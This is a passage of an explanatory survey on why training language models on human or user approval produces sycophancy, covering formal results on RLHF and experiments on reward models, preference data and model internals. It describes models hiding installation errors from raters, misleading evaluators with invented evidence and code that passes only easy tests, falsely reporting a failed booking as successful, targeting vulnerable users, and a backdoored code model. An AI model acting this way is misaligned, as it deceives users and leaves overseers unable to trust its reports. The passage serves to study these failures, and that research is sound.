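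When answers either agree or don't, the covariance equals p(1 − p) times the difference between the two average weights, where p is the base policy's rate of agreement. So training barely changes a model that is already certain of its answer. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.24 at p = 0.4 but only 0.0099 at p = 0.01, because there are almost no agreeing answers for training to make more common.

| Agreement under the base policy | β = 2, agreement earns more | β = 2, correction earns more | β = 10, agreement earns more |
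|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 64% | 20% | 99% |
| 10% | 23% | 4% | 94% |
| 1% | 2.7% | 0.4% | 60% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Shapira and colleagues write that such confidence effectively eliminates the amplification, but the last column shows that this depends on β. Training multiplies the odds of agreement by the ratio of the two weights, which is about 2.7 at β = 2 but 148 at β = 10. Strong enough optimisation can turn a rare lapse into the usual answer, and only an answer that the base policy never gives is completely safe from amplification.

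When optimisation is weak, β is small and e^(βr) is close to 1 + βr, so the change in agreement is roughly β times the covariance between agreement and the reward itself. Agreement then rises if agreeing answers receive a higher average reward than corrections. Shapira and colleagues call the difference between these averages the mean reward gap.

The gap can be a poor guide to the effect of stronger optimisation, because the exponential weights the highest scores so heavily. Suppose every correction scores 1. Nine in ten agreeing answers score 0, but the tenth flatters the user so skilfully that it scores 3. Agreeing answers then average only 0.3, and training at β = 0.5 lowers agreement from 40% to 35%. Training at β = 2 instead raises it to 79%, nearly all of it skilful flattery. A developer who checked the average scores, or tested a lightly trained version, would wrongly expect stronger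 training to reduce agreement. Shapira and colleagues give the opposite counterexample, in which a few excellent corrections overtake mediocre agreement.

Some developers use the reward model to choose among several of the model's answers, without changing the model itself. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar rule for this method, except that only the ranking of the scores matters, not their size. If every agreeing answer outscores every correction, picking the higher-scoring of two answers raises agreement from 40% to 64%, and picking the highest-scoring of four raises it to 87%.

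### How raters' choices bias the scores

In the Bradley–Terry model, a lead of 0.5 means that raters choose the higher-scoring answer about 62% of the time. A mild preference for agreement among raters is therefore enough to raise agreement from 40% to 64%.

Shapira and colleagues measure raters' lean using pairs in which one answer agrees with the false claim and the other corrects it. They average, over all pairs, the log-odds that raters choose the agreeing answer. The log-odds for a pair are positive if raters favour agreement and negative if they favour correction. If the Bradley–Terry model describes raters' choices correctly, this average equals the mean reward gap, so weak optimisation increases agreement exactly when the average is positive.

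Training on approval doesn't always increase agreement, even when raters choose it in most comparisons. Suppose nine in ten agreeing answers beat a correction 60% of the time, while the rest are so absurd that they win only 1% of the time. Raters choose agreement in 54% of comparisons, but the average log-odds of agreement winning are about −0.09, because the few heavy losses outweigh the many narrow wins. Weak optimisation would reduce agreement here, mainly by removing the absurd answers.

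Raters' real choices may also be too inconsistent for any set of scores to reproduce. Shapira and colleagues give an artificial case in which raters lean towards agreement on average, yet the best-fitting reward model scores corrections higher. They prove that this can't happen if the lean is large compared with the reward model's errors. For example, if raters never split more unevenly than 90 to 10 on any comparison and the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, a lean equivalent to choosing agreement 56% of the time guarantees that the model scores agreement higher.

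A rater may prefer an answer that confirms a mistake because it feels kinder or more supportive, even if the rater knows better. Or the rater may share the mistake and mark down the correction as wrong. The superior in Boot and colleagues' paper likewise takes an analyst's disagreement as a sign of poor judgement, even without being vain. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that if shared mistakes matter much, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the question also rates the answers, as when users click a thumbs-up.

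Raters with such a bias can prefer answers that agree with the user, whether the user supports or opposes a policy, and a reward model trained on both kinds of preference will learn to favour agreement itself. Adding raters with different opinions wouldn't necessarily help. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) warns that checking whether raters agree with each other wouldn't necessarily help either, if they share a bias because they work under the same conditions.

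The theorem applies only if the bias toward agreement appears where the user is wrong. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) finds that raters' preferred answers are somewhat more validating on average, but that the largest differences often occur where agreement is appropriate. A general preference for agreement in a set of comparisons is therefore weak evidence that training on those comparisons will increase sycophancy.

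The theorem also explains only the change from the base policy, not how sycophantic the base policy was. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, found that most of the sycophancy in three open model families was present before any preference training. Shapira and colleagues' calculations also assume unlimited comparisons and perfect optimisation. With fewer comparisons, a model could also find answers that score well only because the reward model misjudges them, which the theorem doesn't cover.

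### A penalty for agreeing with false claims

Developers could leave the raters alone and correct the scores. Shapira and colleagues work out the smallest correction that stops training from raising agreement with a false claim. They subtract a fixed amount, λ (lambda), from the reward of every answer that agrees:

λ = (1/β) × ln(average weight of agreeing answers / average weight of corrections)

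If the formula gives a negative number, training is already reducing agreement and the penalty is zero. In the first example, the ratio of weights is e²/e¹, so λ is 0.5. Agreement and correction then both earn 0.5, and agreement stays at 40%. In the example with the skilful flatterer, no penalty is needed at β = 0.5, but a penalty of about 0.86 is needed at β = 2, so a developer who trains harder may have to recalculate the penalty.

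The penalty is the same for every agreeing answer, so it doesn't change which of them training favours. Shapira and colleagues prove that the resulting policy is as close to the one ordinary training would have produced as any policy can be without agreeing more often than the base policy. The model therefore keeps whatever else raters taught it about clarity or tone, as far as that limit allows.

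However, the penalty only keeps agreement at the base policy's rate, so a model that started out endorsing 40% of false claims still endorses 40%. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would also be impractical, so Shapira and colleagues suggest a single one for all prompts that contain a false claim. This prevents average agreement from rising, but agreement can still rise on some prompts if it falls on others.

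Developers also need to know which claims are false, because a penalty applied to every prompt would punish the model for agreeing with users who are right. They need a reliable detector of agreement too, and a model can endorse a claim just by choosing which facts to mention. Shapira and colleagues warn that training against an imperfect detector may exploit its mistakes. The model would then probably learn to agree in ways the detector misses, much as an officer who can't safely exaggerate an estimate might leave a cheaper option off the list.

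### When raters see only part of the work

So far the rater has read the whole answer, but an AI agent that installs software or searches files does much of its work out of sight, and the rater may see only a log. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, model a rater who sees part of what happened, forms a belief about the rest, and prefers whichever work seems better given that belief. Although this rater has no liking for agreement and wants only good work, training on the rater's choices favours work that looks good, which may not be the best work.

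In their main example, an AI agent has to install software and can hide any error messages. An empty log could mean that it skipped the installation or that it tried, failed and hid the failure. Using invented figures, suppose that a successful installation is worth 6, a failure the user can see is worth −4, a hidden failure is worth −8 because the user discovers it much later, and skipping is worth 0. Installation succeeds half the time, and the log of a success looks the same whether or not the agent would have hidden an error. The table compares what each course of action is actually worth on average with how it looks to two raters.

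| What the AI agent does | True value | To a rater who thinks 20% of empty logs hide a failure | To a rater who thinks 80% do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installs, shows errors | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Installs, hides errors | −1 | 2.2 | −0.2 |
| Skips the installation | 0 | −1.6 | −6.4 |

Hiding errors is the worst policy, but it looks like the best to a trusting rater. With these figures, training favours hiding errors if the rater thinks that fewer than half of empty logs conceal a failure. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which means that the trained policy makes raters overestimate its work more than the best policy does, and also looks better to them. The definition doesn't require the AI agent to intend anything or know that a rater exists. It doesn't require a false statement either, so hiding errors here is withholding, in the terms used for human agents.

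More suspicion doesn't fully solve the problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the AI agent asks for a long, detailed log that the user would rather not read. Suppose a quiet success is worth 6, a success with the long log is worth 5, and a failure is worth 0. A rater who thinks an empty log means success only half the time will value it at 3, so training favours the long log. Lang and colleagues call it overjustification when an AI agent does worse work to avoid being underrated. They compare it to a doctoral student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work was done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

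Their Theorem 4.5 shows that the trained policy must display deceptive inflation, overjustification or both in a wide class of cases. The theorem applies when what happened fully determines what the rater sees, the trained policy looks best to the rater but isn't really best, and the policy that is really best doesn't look best. It doesn't establish how often this happens. If raters can see everything that matters, the policy that looks best may also be the one that is best.

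A rater who reasoned perfectly and knew exactly how the AI agent behaved would not be misled on average, just as a superior who knows that every manager understates delays by a month can add the month back. Raters seldom know this, and the behaviour they are judging changes during training. The receivers in Jin and colleagues' experiment trusted silence too much until they got repeated feedback. Raters don't get such feedback on work they can't see.

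Developers could instead take account of what the rater was able to see. Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated raters in four versions of the two examples. Ordinary training failed to find the best policy in any of them, and the adjusted training found it in three, once by luck according to their analysis. In the fourth, raters' choices didn't contain the necessary information, because a successful installation looks the same whether or not the AI agent was ready to hide an error. No number of comparisons can show how much the rater would mind that readiness. The method also requires developers to know what raters believe about the work they can't see, though where the choices contain enough information, small errors about those beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values. Developers could also pay for some complete inspections and mix them with cheaper partial ones.

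### The adviser and the trained model

These results resemble the models of human advice, but the resemblance depends on assumptions that fit a trained model to different degrees.

Prendergast's worker conforms only if there is some hint of the boss's opinion. A user often states an opinion in the question, which is a much clearer hint than most employees get. But the user isn't usually the person whose approval trained the model. Training teaches the model patterns that raters rewarded over many conversations, such as endorsing whatever opinion a prompt contains. The model then applies these patterns to users who may have wanted to be corrected. An employee would eventually notice that a boss wanted to be corrected, but a model whose training has ended can adjust only to what the user says in the conversation.

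A human adviser with a stake in the outcome, like Schlesinger, will accept some penalty to prevent a bad decision. Shapira and colleagues' formula accounts for what happens to the user afterwards only if raters took it into account. The penalty for drifting from the base policy limits the reward's effect. It works a little like the guilt or risk of exposure that stopped the manager from understating a delay by more than a month, except that it pulls the model towards the base policy's behaviour rather than towards the truth. If the base policy was already sycophantic, the drift penalty slows down training that would make the model more honest.

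Another difference is that human agents shirk partly because work is tiring, and Levitt and Snyder's principal has to pay for their effort. In these theories, effort is no burden to an AI model, but training can still stop it from looking for bad news. Suppose an AI agent can test its own program before reporting that the program works. If failed tests appear in the log and lower its ratings, and raters don't notice when it runs no tests, training will make the agent test less often. Denisenko and colleagues' adviser avoids an investigation because the findings would lead to unwelcome changes. The AI agent also learns to avoid testing, but without comparing what would happen with and without the tests.

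A human adviser usually answers to one principal, but an AI system has several. Developers choose the training procedure, raters supply the approval and users receive the answers. Users can therefore get answers that flatter because of the raters' preferences, even though the developer wants accuracy. Separating the roles also gives developers an advantage over most human principals. They can set the reward for an unwelcome answer before the model gives one, and a training program will apply it automatically, unaffected by anger. Levitt and Snyder's principal has trouble making such a promise believable.

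The largest difference is that the adviser in the earlier worked example predicts a penalty and decides whether to risk it, while training changes how common each answer is without predicting anything. If β rises slightly in Shapira and colleagues' formula, each answer's probability changes in proportion to the probability itself and to how far the answer's reward is above or below the average. Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how successful types spread through a population. *Heterogeneous Learning in Zero-Sum Stochastic Games with Incomplete Information* (2011) reports that some simple forms of reinforcement learning also follow it when each learning step is very small. A type that is absent from the population can't spread, however successful it would have been, which is why the last row of the first table contains only zeros.

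Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen (2026), in *The Algorithmic Advantage*, make the sender in Crawford and Sobel's game a learner without foresight. It keeps a running estimate of what each message has earned in each situation, and sends messages with higher estimates more often. The receiver always knows the sender's current habits and responds as well as possible. When the two want the same thing, the sender learns to be informative even if its first messages are meaningless. In the version they simulated, it always achieved at least 98% of the benefit of full information.

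When the sender prefers a higher response than the receiver, learning never settles. The coarse messages that Crawford and Sobel predicted for rational agents, such as "poor" and "good", don't persist. In the simulations, the sender used the same message for all facts above a threshold. Below it, nearly every fact had its own message, but the sender kept drifting towards the message for the next higher fact, and the receiver kept discounting. Exaggeration therefore doesn't require foresight, and a learner of this kind can be more informative than a rational agent. Both sides did better in the simulations than in the best of Crawford and Sobel's equilibria. However, these learners are far simpler than language models, and the result depends on a receiver who keeps adjusting to the sender. A reward model that stays fixed while developers train against it can't adjust for the exaggeration.

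| Result for human agents | Can rewarding past behaviour produce it without foresight? |
|---|---|
| Workers repeat the boss's opinion (Prendergast) | Yes, if agreeing answers score higher |
| Analysts avoid disagreeing because it looks like poor judgement (Boot and colleagues) | Yes, if raters share the mistake and mark down corrections |
| Biased advisers exaggerate (Crawford and Sobel) | Yes, but the stable, coarse messages do not appear in Calvano and colleagues' version |
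| Agents hide bad evidence from trusting readers (Jin and colleagues) | Yes, if raters don't see what is missing |
| Officers shirk less when they expect more punishment (Feaver) | Only after the new punishments have affected training |
| Controllers report less after seeing colleagues on trial | No; they reacted to a penalty they had not received |
| Agents commit to full disclosure to protect their reputation (Orzach) | Not in Orzach's form, because they have to anticipate how the principal will interpret their choice |

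The Danish parliament could change what controllers reported by announcing immunity, because people can respond to a rule before it has been applied to them. An announcement can change a habit that training has produced in a model only if the model can understand the announcement and has learned to act on such information. Otherwise, developers would have to retrain the model with different rewards.

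RLHF may be more like a leader replacing sceptical advisers than frightening them. A frightened adviser hides an honest opinion, whereas training could produce a model with no separate honest opinion to hide. The theorems describe only a trained model's answers, not its beliefs, so they don't establish whether its sycophancy counts as distortion.

### Whether "incentive" is the right word

In *Reward is not the optimization target*, the AI researcher Alex Turner argues that reward strengthens the computations that led to it, and that a trained system need not value reward or try to obtain it. He therefore objects to the picture behind saying, as an economist would, that RLHF gives the model an incentive to agree. In his example, a person trains an AI by pressing a button each time it puts rubbish in a bin. This strengthens whatever in the system recognises rubbish and picks it up. The system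 becomes good at putting rubbish away, but it won't necessarily try to seize the button, because thoughts about the button played no part in earning the reward.

Turner reserves the term "reward optimizer" for a system that would reliably choose getting reward without completing the task over completing the task without getting reward. By that standard, a model that flatters users is aiming at approval only if it prefers the high rating to everything that normally comes with it. Such a model might, for instance, tamper with the record of ratings when it could have pleased the user instead.

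Turner argues that keeping the models that earn the most reward doesn't necessarily produce models that seek reward, just as evolution selected for genetic success without producing animals that pursue genetic success itself. Selecting for reward also selects for whatever accompanies it in training. If agreement, pleasant wording and satisfied users all go with high ratings, developers can't tell from the ratings alone which of them a trained model is aiming at, or whether it is aiming at anything.

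Other critics point out that the answer depends on the algorithm. A system that plans by searching for the actions with the highest predicted reward does aim at reward. Turner limits his claim to methods that adjust behaviour directly, without such a search, including PPO, a common algorithm for RLHF. But language models learn from human writing before RLHF begins, and that writing includes a lot about pleasing judges and passing tests. The models could therefore already reason about what a rater wants, and RLHF could strengthen that reasoning. In a note he added in 2025, Turner agreed that RLHF may well reinforce such thoughts and wrote that the question is empirical.

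*Two notions of a goal* distinguishes a goal as a state that a system acts to bring about from a goal as a measure of success. Reward is certainly a measure of success in RLHF, since it determines how the model changes. Turner and his critics disagree about whether the model also acts to bring reward about. The two notions are easy to confuse in people, who learn and act at the same time, but a model only acts once its training has ended.

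"Incentive" is a reasonable word for what the training procedure rewards. The rise from 40% to 64% agreement follows from the formula whether or not the model represents approval, so a developer can predict the effect of training without settling the dispute. The word is misleading when used to predict how a trained model will behave once the rewards change or disappear. A human adviser who agrees only to avoid punishment can speak freely after the principal has retired. A model with a plain habit of agreeing will continue to agree when nobody is rating it, whereas one that predicts what raters want may behave differently if it infers that its answers won't be rated. Telling a model that its answers won't be rated could help to distinguish these cases, but only if the model treats that as true. Even a plain habit may also weaken because the new prompt is unlike those used in training.

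## Experiments that train models on approval

The theorems give conditions under which training on approval will raise agreement with false claims. Experiments are needed to find out how often real raters, reward models and language models meet those conditions, and the results have changed a good deal since the first experiments.

### Early findings

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) asked models for opinions after showing them a short biography that revealed the user's views. The largest models, with 52 billion parameters, gave the answer that matched the user's view more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and about research on language processing. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* that the models already agreed with users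 before RLHF, which neither added to the tendency nor removed it.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) found evidence that human raters reward agreement. The researchers described each pair of answers in a set of human comparisons published by the AI company Anthropic by 23 features, then estimated how each feature affected the raters' choices. Other things being equal, raters were somewhat more likely to choose an answer if it matched the user's beliefs or if it was truthful.

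They also tested the reward model behind Anthropic's assistant Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. When the correction was also written to be helpful, the model usually scored the correction higher, although it still favored the sycophantic answer 45% of the time on the hardest misconceptions. The difference suggests that much of the 95% result came from the model giving curt answers lower scores. During Claude 2's reinforcement learning, some kinds of sycophancy increased and others did not.

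Training without approval ratings can also raise agreement. Wei, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models*, found that Google's Flan-PaLM repeated a user's opinion 26.0% more often than PaLM, the base model of the same size. Google had trained Flan-PaLM to follow instructions by showing it example answers, with no raters choosing between them. Wei and colleagues also reduced the tendency without raters, by adding training examples in which the truth of a claim was unrelated to the user's opinion of it. The models then repeated users' opinions up to 10.0% less often on questions with no correct answer.

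By the end of 2023 the evidence on base models was contradictory. Wei and colleagues had found sycophancy in the larger PaLM base models, but the blogger nostalgebraist repeated one of Perez's tests on OpenAI's base models and found little or none.

Later work also suggests that raters' preference for flattery is weaker and less consistent than it first appeared. *From Preference Data to Personalization* cites a study of four comparison datasets in which preferred answers were flattering slightly more often than rejected ones. In the three datasets the paper examines itself, ties are common and the size of the preference varies. A slight preference can still matter under strong optimisation, but it makes it harder to predict in which direction training on any particular dataset will push a model.

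### How reward models score a user's mistake

Shapira and colleagues tested their theory on questions with known answers, mostly from the general-knowledge collections TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. They put a mistake into the prompt rather than the raters' judgements. In some prompts, the user suggests a wrong answer and adds "but I'm really not sure". In others, the user objects to the model's answer and asks whether it is sure.

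A language model wrote 128 answers to each prompt, half under instructions to support the user and half under instructions to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons then scored the answers. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, answers that agreed with the user had the higher average score. This share was about the same for a reward model with 0.4 billion parameters as for one with 7 billion, and slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. On the other prompts, the reward models gave corrections the higher average score, so weak optimisation on those prompts should make a model more honest.

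Agreement may not explain all of the 30–40%. The two sets of answers differ in tone as well as content, and Shapira and colleagues acknowledge that the reward models may have been rewarding an encouraging style instead. Their list of prompt types also includes one in which the user suggests the correct answer, and one printed example asks for the model's favourite colour. If such prompts count towards the total, a false answer gets the higher reward on a smaller share of prompts.

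They then had a different language model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Picking from more answers produced more agreement on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement, and less on the others. This partly follows from the design, because the same reward model was used to sort the prompts and pick the answers. The result is still informative because scores for one model's instructed answers predicted how selection would affect agreement in another model's ordinary answers.

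The evidence on training itself is thinner. Shapira and colleagues compared two public versions of a Llama 3 model, before and after RLHF, and found more sycophancy afterwards. They trained neither version, so they couldn't change the raters' bias while keeping everything else the same. They also didn't test their proposed penalty for agreeing with false claims. However, they cite a 2024 experiment in which Papadatos and Freedman subtracted a measure of agreement from the reward and got less sycophancy when choosing the best of several answers.

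### More convincing, but no more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models on two tasks and then had people judge the results. The models had to answer a two-choice question about a long passage and argue for the answer, or write a program. The researchers chose tasks with known solutions so they could compare what people approved with what was right.

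The researchers started from models with 7 billion parameters and trained them with PPO. For the questions, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's careful judgements of similar arguments, and the other on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, they had too few human judgements to train a reward model. A pilot study had shown that people check a program with two or three simple tests, so the researchers rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available. This reward's correlation with human judgements was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between two people's judgements.

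The evaluators were 35 experienced readers and 10 students who could program. They had three minutes for each question and ten for each program, earned more for correct judgements, and did not know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and reward | Change in share approved | Evaluators' error rate | Share of wrong outputs approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, careful judgements | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
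| Questions, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but correctness barely improved. In the first row, the evaluators ended up doing worse than chance. If correctness stayed the same, a 15.6-point rise in errors and a 6-point rise in approval mean that approvals of wrong answers rose by about 11 points while approvals of right answers fell by about 5, so greater generosity alone does not explain the errors.

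Evaluators used their full three minutes on questions both before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on programs written after it, so lack of effort doesn't explain this result. The error rate also rose for 71% to 90% of evaluators, depending on the task and reward, which rules out a few gullible people as the cause. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, the models did become more accurate and their mistakes misled people far less often, so the fault lay in the reward rather than in reinforcement learning itself.

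The evaluators' comments suggest that the models' errors were harder to spot after RLHF. Models invented evidence both before and after, but the later inventions were relevant and sometimes included statistics. Before RLHF, a model might start by defending one answer and finish by defending the other, which exposed the error, whereas afterwards its wrong arguments were consistent. Wrong programs became harder to read and more likely to pass whatever tests the evaluators wrote. In one case, the program written after RLHF passed all of the evaluator's tests but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the program written before.

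This problem resembles that of Lang and colleagues' rater, who sees only part of the work. It differs from agreeing with a user, because the prompts contained no opinion to agree with. Most people would need a quarter of an hour to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or parts of words), so an evaluator with three minutes has to judge largely by the argument. Raters with more time might be harder to mislead, and the models were small even for the time. But the raters did not punish bad news or prefer any particular answer. They were trying to be right and earned more when they were, yet training on judgements like theirs still made mistakes harder to catch.

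### Training on users' ratings

Users have less time and less training than Wen's evaluators, but their ratings are a tempting source of data because millions of people click a thumbs-up without being paid. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on such ratings from simulated users, in settings that resembled ordinary use. The models reliably learned to manipulate and deceive users in ways that earned good ratings. In one setting, a model that helped users book travel learned to tell them that a booking had succeeded when it had failed. This can earn a good rating because a user who rates the conversation immediately doesn't yet know that the booking failed.

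Even when only 2% of the simulated users were open to manipulation, models learned to recognise and target them while behaving properly with the rest. Such a model can look honest in testing. A developer who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing no vulnerable users, and if one or two appear, the bad answers may look like accidents.

Williams and Carroll tried to reduce the manipulation by mixing in safety training and using another model to filter out bad answers. These methods helped in some settings but backfired in others, where the manipulation sometimes became subtler.

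A language model simulated the users, and it may reward manipulation more readily than people do. The experiment shows what training does if some users reward manipulation, but it doesn't measure how many real users would. OpenAI's withdrawal of a ChatGPT update in 2025 is a case involving real users.

### Which stage of training adds agreement

Companies that publish a model at each stage of its training make it possible to see when sycophancy appears. Yao and colleagues tested 13 such versions from five families, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The stages run from the base model, through supervised fine-tuning (imitating good example answers), to training on preferences and release. (In this literature "base model" means a model before any of these later stages, whereas the base policy in the theorems has usually been through fine-tuning already.)

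They argue that earlier researchers disagreed partly because they counted how often a model changed its answer. That number depends on both how strongly a suggestion sways the model and how firm its original answer was. Suppose two models favour the right answer, one by 1 unit of log-odds and the other by 4, and a user's suggestion moves each of them 2 units towards a wrong answer. Only the first model changes its answer, though the suggestion influenced both equally.

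Models varied widely in how firmly they held their answers. Later training made the typical margin by which a model favored its answer two to twenty times larger, but improved accuracy only slightly on most tests. A trained model may therefore change its answers less often while giving the user's claim as much weight as before, and the larger margin protects its wrong answers as much as its right ones.

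Yao and colleagues then separated two behaviours. The first is deference to a claim made in the prompt alongside the question, such as "I think the answer is B". Every base model already showed it, and gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons between sources and wordings in each model family and data set, and the difference went in the same direction in the base model and its released version in 196 of 200 cases. Much of this influence was not really deference, because mentioning an option without endorsing it had between half and all of the effect of a professor's endorsement.

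The second behaviour is abandoning a correct answer when the user objects. After the model had answered correctly, the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." Base models mostly kept their answers. Every later version abandoned its answers more often than its base model did, however firmly it had held them. Released models abandoned more than half of their loosely held answers and between 6% and 52% of their most firmly held ones.

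When the user named a wrong alternative instead, the later versions switched to it in 61–100% of cases. The same sentence changed only 12–52% of answers when it came before the question. The Allen Institute for AI's OLMo-2 models gave up all of their firmest answers at every later stage. Yao and colleagues call this compliance, because a model that treated the objection as evidence would give up its loosely held answers first. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 did behave that way, giving up nearly all its loosest answers but only about a quarter of its firmest.

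Training on approval isn't the only source of this second behaviour either. It was already present after supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In the Tülu 3 family, also from the Allen Institute, the fine-tuned version gave way most, and preference training reduced the problem. In OLMo-2, the behaviour increased at each stage.

Gupta, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reach a different conclusion about base models in *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases*. They tested seven kinds of misleading cue, including a user's suggestion, irrelevant facts and examples with wrong answers, and counted how often a model switched from the right answer to the one the cue favoured.

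| Family | Answers switched by the base model | Answers switched by the released model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 | 11 | about 5,950 |
| Gemma 2 | 62 | about 5,220 |
| Mistral | 95 | about 5,630 |
| OLMo-2 | 280 | about 7,150 |
| Qwen2.5 | 5,580 | about 3,680 |

Four of the five base models hardly ever switched. The Qwen2.5 base model switched more often than the released version. This may be because Alibaba had used earlier trained assistants to write and filter some of its pretraining text, but Gupta and colleagues could not test this.

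The two studies share four of these families, yet Yao and colleagues found that a suggestion in the prompt changed base models' answers more often than trained models'. They attribute the conflict to the difference between influence and firmness, but that can't be the whole explanation, because here both teams counted changed answers. The studies also used different prompts. Gupta and colleagues gave base models the text written for trained assistants, and a base model trained on little text in that format might be less affected by anything in it, including the cue. That would also fit the exception, since Qwen2.5's base model was probably trained on a good deal of such text. Nobody has tested this explanation, and until someone does, claims about whether base models are sycophantic depend on how the models were prompted.

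A test that uses one wording can therefore support almost any account of where sycophancy begins. The narrower finding that giving way to a bare objection mostly appears after pretraining is more secure, but it has exceptions. Yao and colleagues cite a study by Genadi and colleagues (2026) in which base models with 3–4 billion parameters abandoned about half of their answers when challenged this way.

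### Preferences that never mention agreement

After preference training, OLMo 3 was more than twice as likely to abandon a correct answer when challenged. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested it on 1,000 multiple-choice questions that every model in the study had answered correctly. They challenged each answer in 11 ways, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The model switched to a wrong answer in 12% of cases before preference training and 32% after it.

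The comparisons did not reward agreement, which would have been the obvious explanation. Agreement appeared in 5.93% of the preferred answers and 6.41% of the rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's premise, that answer was preferred 10.6% of the time if the premise was false and 87.3% of the time if it was true. Judged on content, these comparisons should have taught the model to correct people, but hardly any of them involved a user challenging a fact.

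The cause was which model had written each answer. For about half of the pairs, nobody had judged the two answers. The developers assumed that a large model, Qwen3-32B, writes better than a much smaller one, Qwen3-0.6B, so they labelled the large model's answer as preferred. The large model also gives way to objections 22.5 times as often as the small one.

The training method, direct preference optimization (DPO), makes the preferred model's style more likely and the rejected model's style less likely. In effect, it rewards an answer by how much more likely the preferred model would be to write it. If the two models answered an objection and only one gave way, then with a ratio of 22.5 it would be the preferred large model at least 96% of the time. The labels therefore act like those of a rater who nearly always prefers giving way, although the data contain almost no such comparisons.

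The strongest evidence comes from reversing the labels. Blank and colleagues started with a model that gave way 12% of the time. A copy trained with the large model's answers labeled as preferred gave way 35% of the time, while a copy trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped gave way 0.6% of the time. Across 15 copies trained on answers from different pairs of models, the ratio between the rates at which the two models in each pair gave way accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in how often the copies gave way.

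Six other ways of training on comparisons had at least as large an effect as the original preference training. Imitating only the preferred answers produced less than half of the increase. The problem came from pairs throughout the data set. Removing the 60,000 pairs that seemed most responsible did not reduce it, and training on a random 75,000 of the roughly 260,000 pairs produced the full increase.

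Developers hoping to prevent sycophancy by removing flattering examples would have found almost nothing to remove here. Choosing answers from a wide range of models seems to help. The official Tülu 3 data, in which another model judged answers from many sources, slightly lowered the rate of giving way, consistent with Yao and colleagues' findings. When Blank and colleagues replaced those answers with ones from the large and small Qwen models, the rate more than doubled instead.

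These results undermine the usual explanation of where a reward that favors agreement comes from, though they don't contradict Shapira and colleagues' theorem, which takes the reward as given. A model can learn deference from comparisons in which no rater, human or artificial, showed a preference for agreement. The nearest equivalent among human advisers would be a new recruit who copies a senior colleague's reports to learn good writing and also picks up the colleague's deference. Blank and colleagues studied only small models that answered in a word or two, so the same mechanism may explain less of the sycophancy in larger models.

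### Whether the right answer is still there

The theorems did not settle whether a model's sycophancy counts as distortion. It is hard to establish what a model "believes", but researchers can look for signs that it still represents the truth when it endorses a falsehood.

The simplest way to check whether ignorance explains a model's wrong answer is to ask the same question without offering an opinion. Wei and colleagues asked models about sums that were clearly wrong. The models rejected the sums when the user gave no view but could still endorse them when the user agreed with them, so ignorance can't explain the endorsements. The result doesn't show whether the user's view changed the model's internal estimate or only its reply.

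Researchers can also read the numbers a model computes while it processes a prompt. Gupta and colleagues averaged these numbers over cases where a model gave in to a cue, then subtracted the average over cases where it resisted. The difference is a direction in the model's internal state, and a new case's position along that direction predicted whether the model would give in. Given one case where the model gave in and one where it resisted, this measure correctly told them apart 69–82% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 50% for guessing.

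Gupta and colleagues then subtracted this direction while a model was answering. This restored the right answer in 7–20% of the cases where a cue had displaced it, compared with under 5% for a random direction of the same size. Where subtracting the direction restored the right answer, the model could evidently still produce it despite the cue. In the other 80–93% of cases, the right answer may have been lost, or the method may have been too crude to recover it, since they kept the intervention weak enough to preserve at least 90% of the answers that were already correct.

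Other evidence points the other way. In a 2026 study cited by Yao and colleagues, Joswin and colleagues found that when a wrong claim came from a more authoritative source, less of the correct answer could be read from the model's later computations. A model in that condition resembles an adviser who has been persuaded more than one who is frightened.

Wen and colleagues tried a lie detector of this kind on their programs. The detector had almost perfectly identified bad programs from a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code in response to a certain trigger, but it did little better than chance on programs from ordinary RLHF. The RLHF model may have had no internal sign that its programs were wrong, in which case it was misleading people without misreporting anything it represented. Or the sign may have existed in a form the detector couldn't recognise.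 Either way, a method that detects deliberately trained deception may miss deception that training produces by accident.

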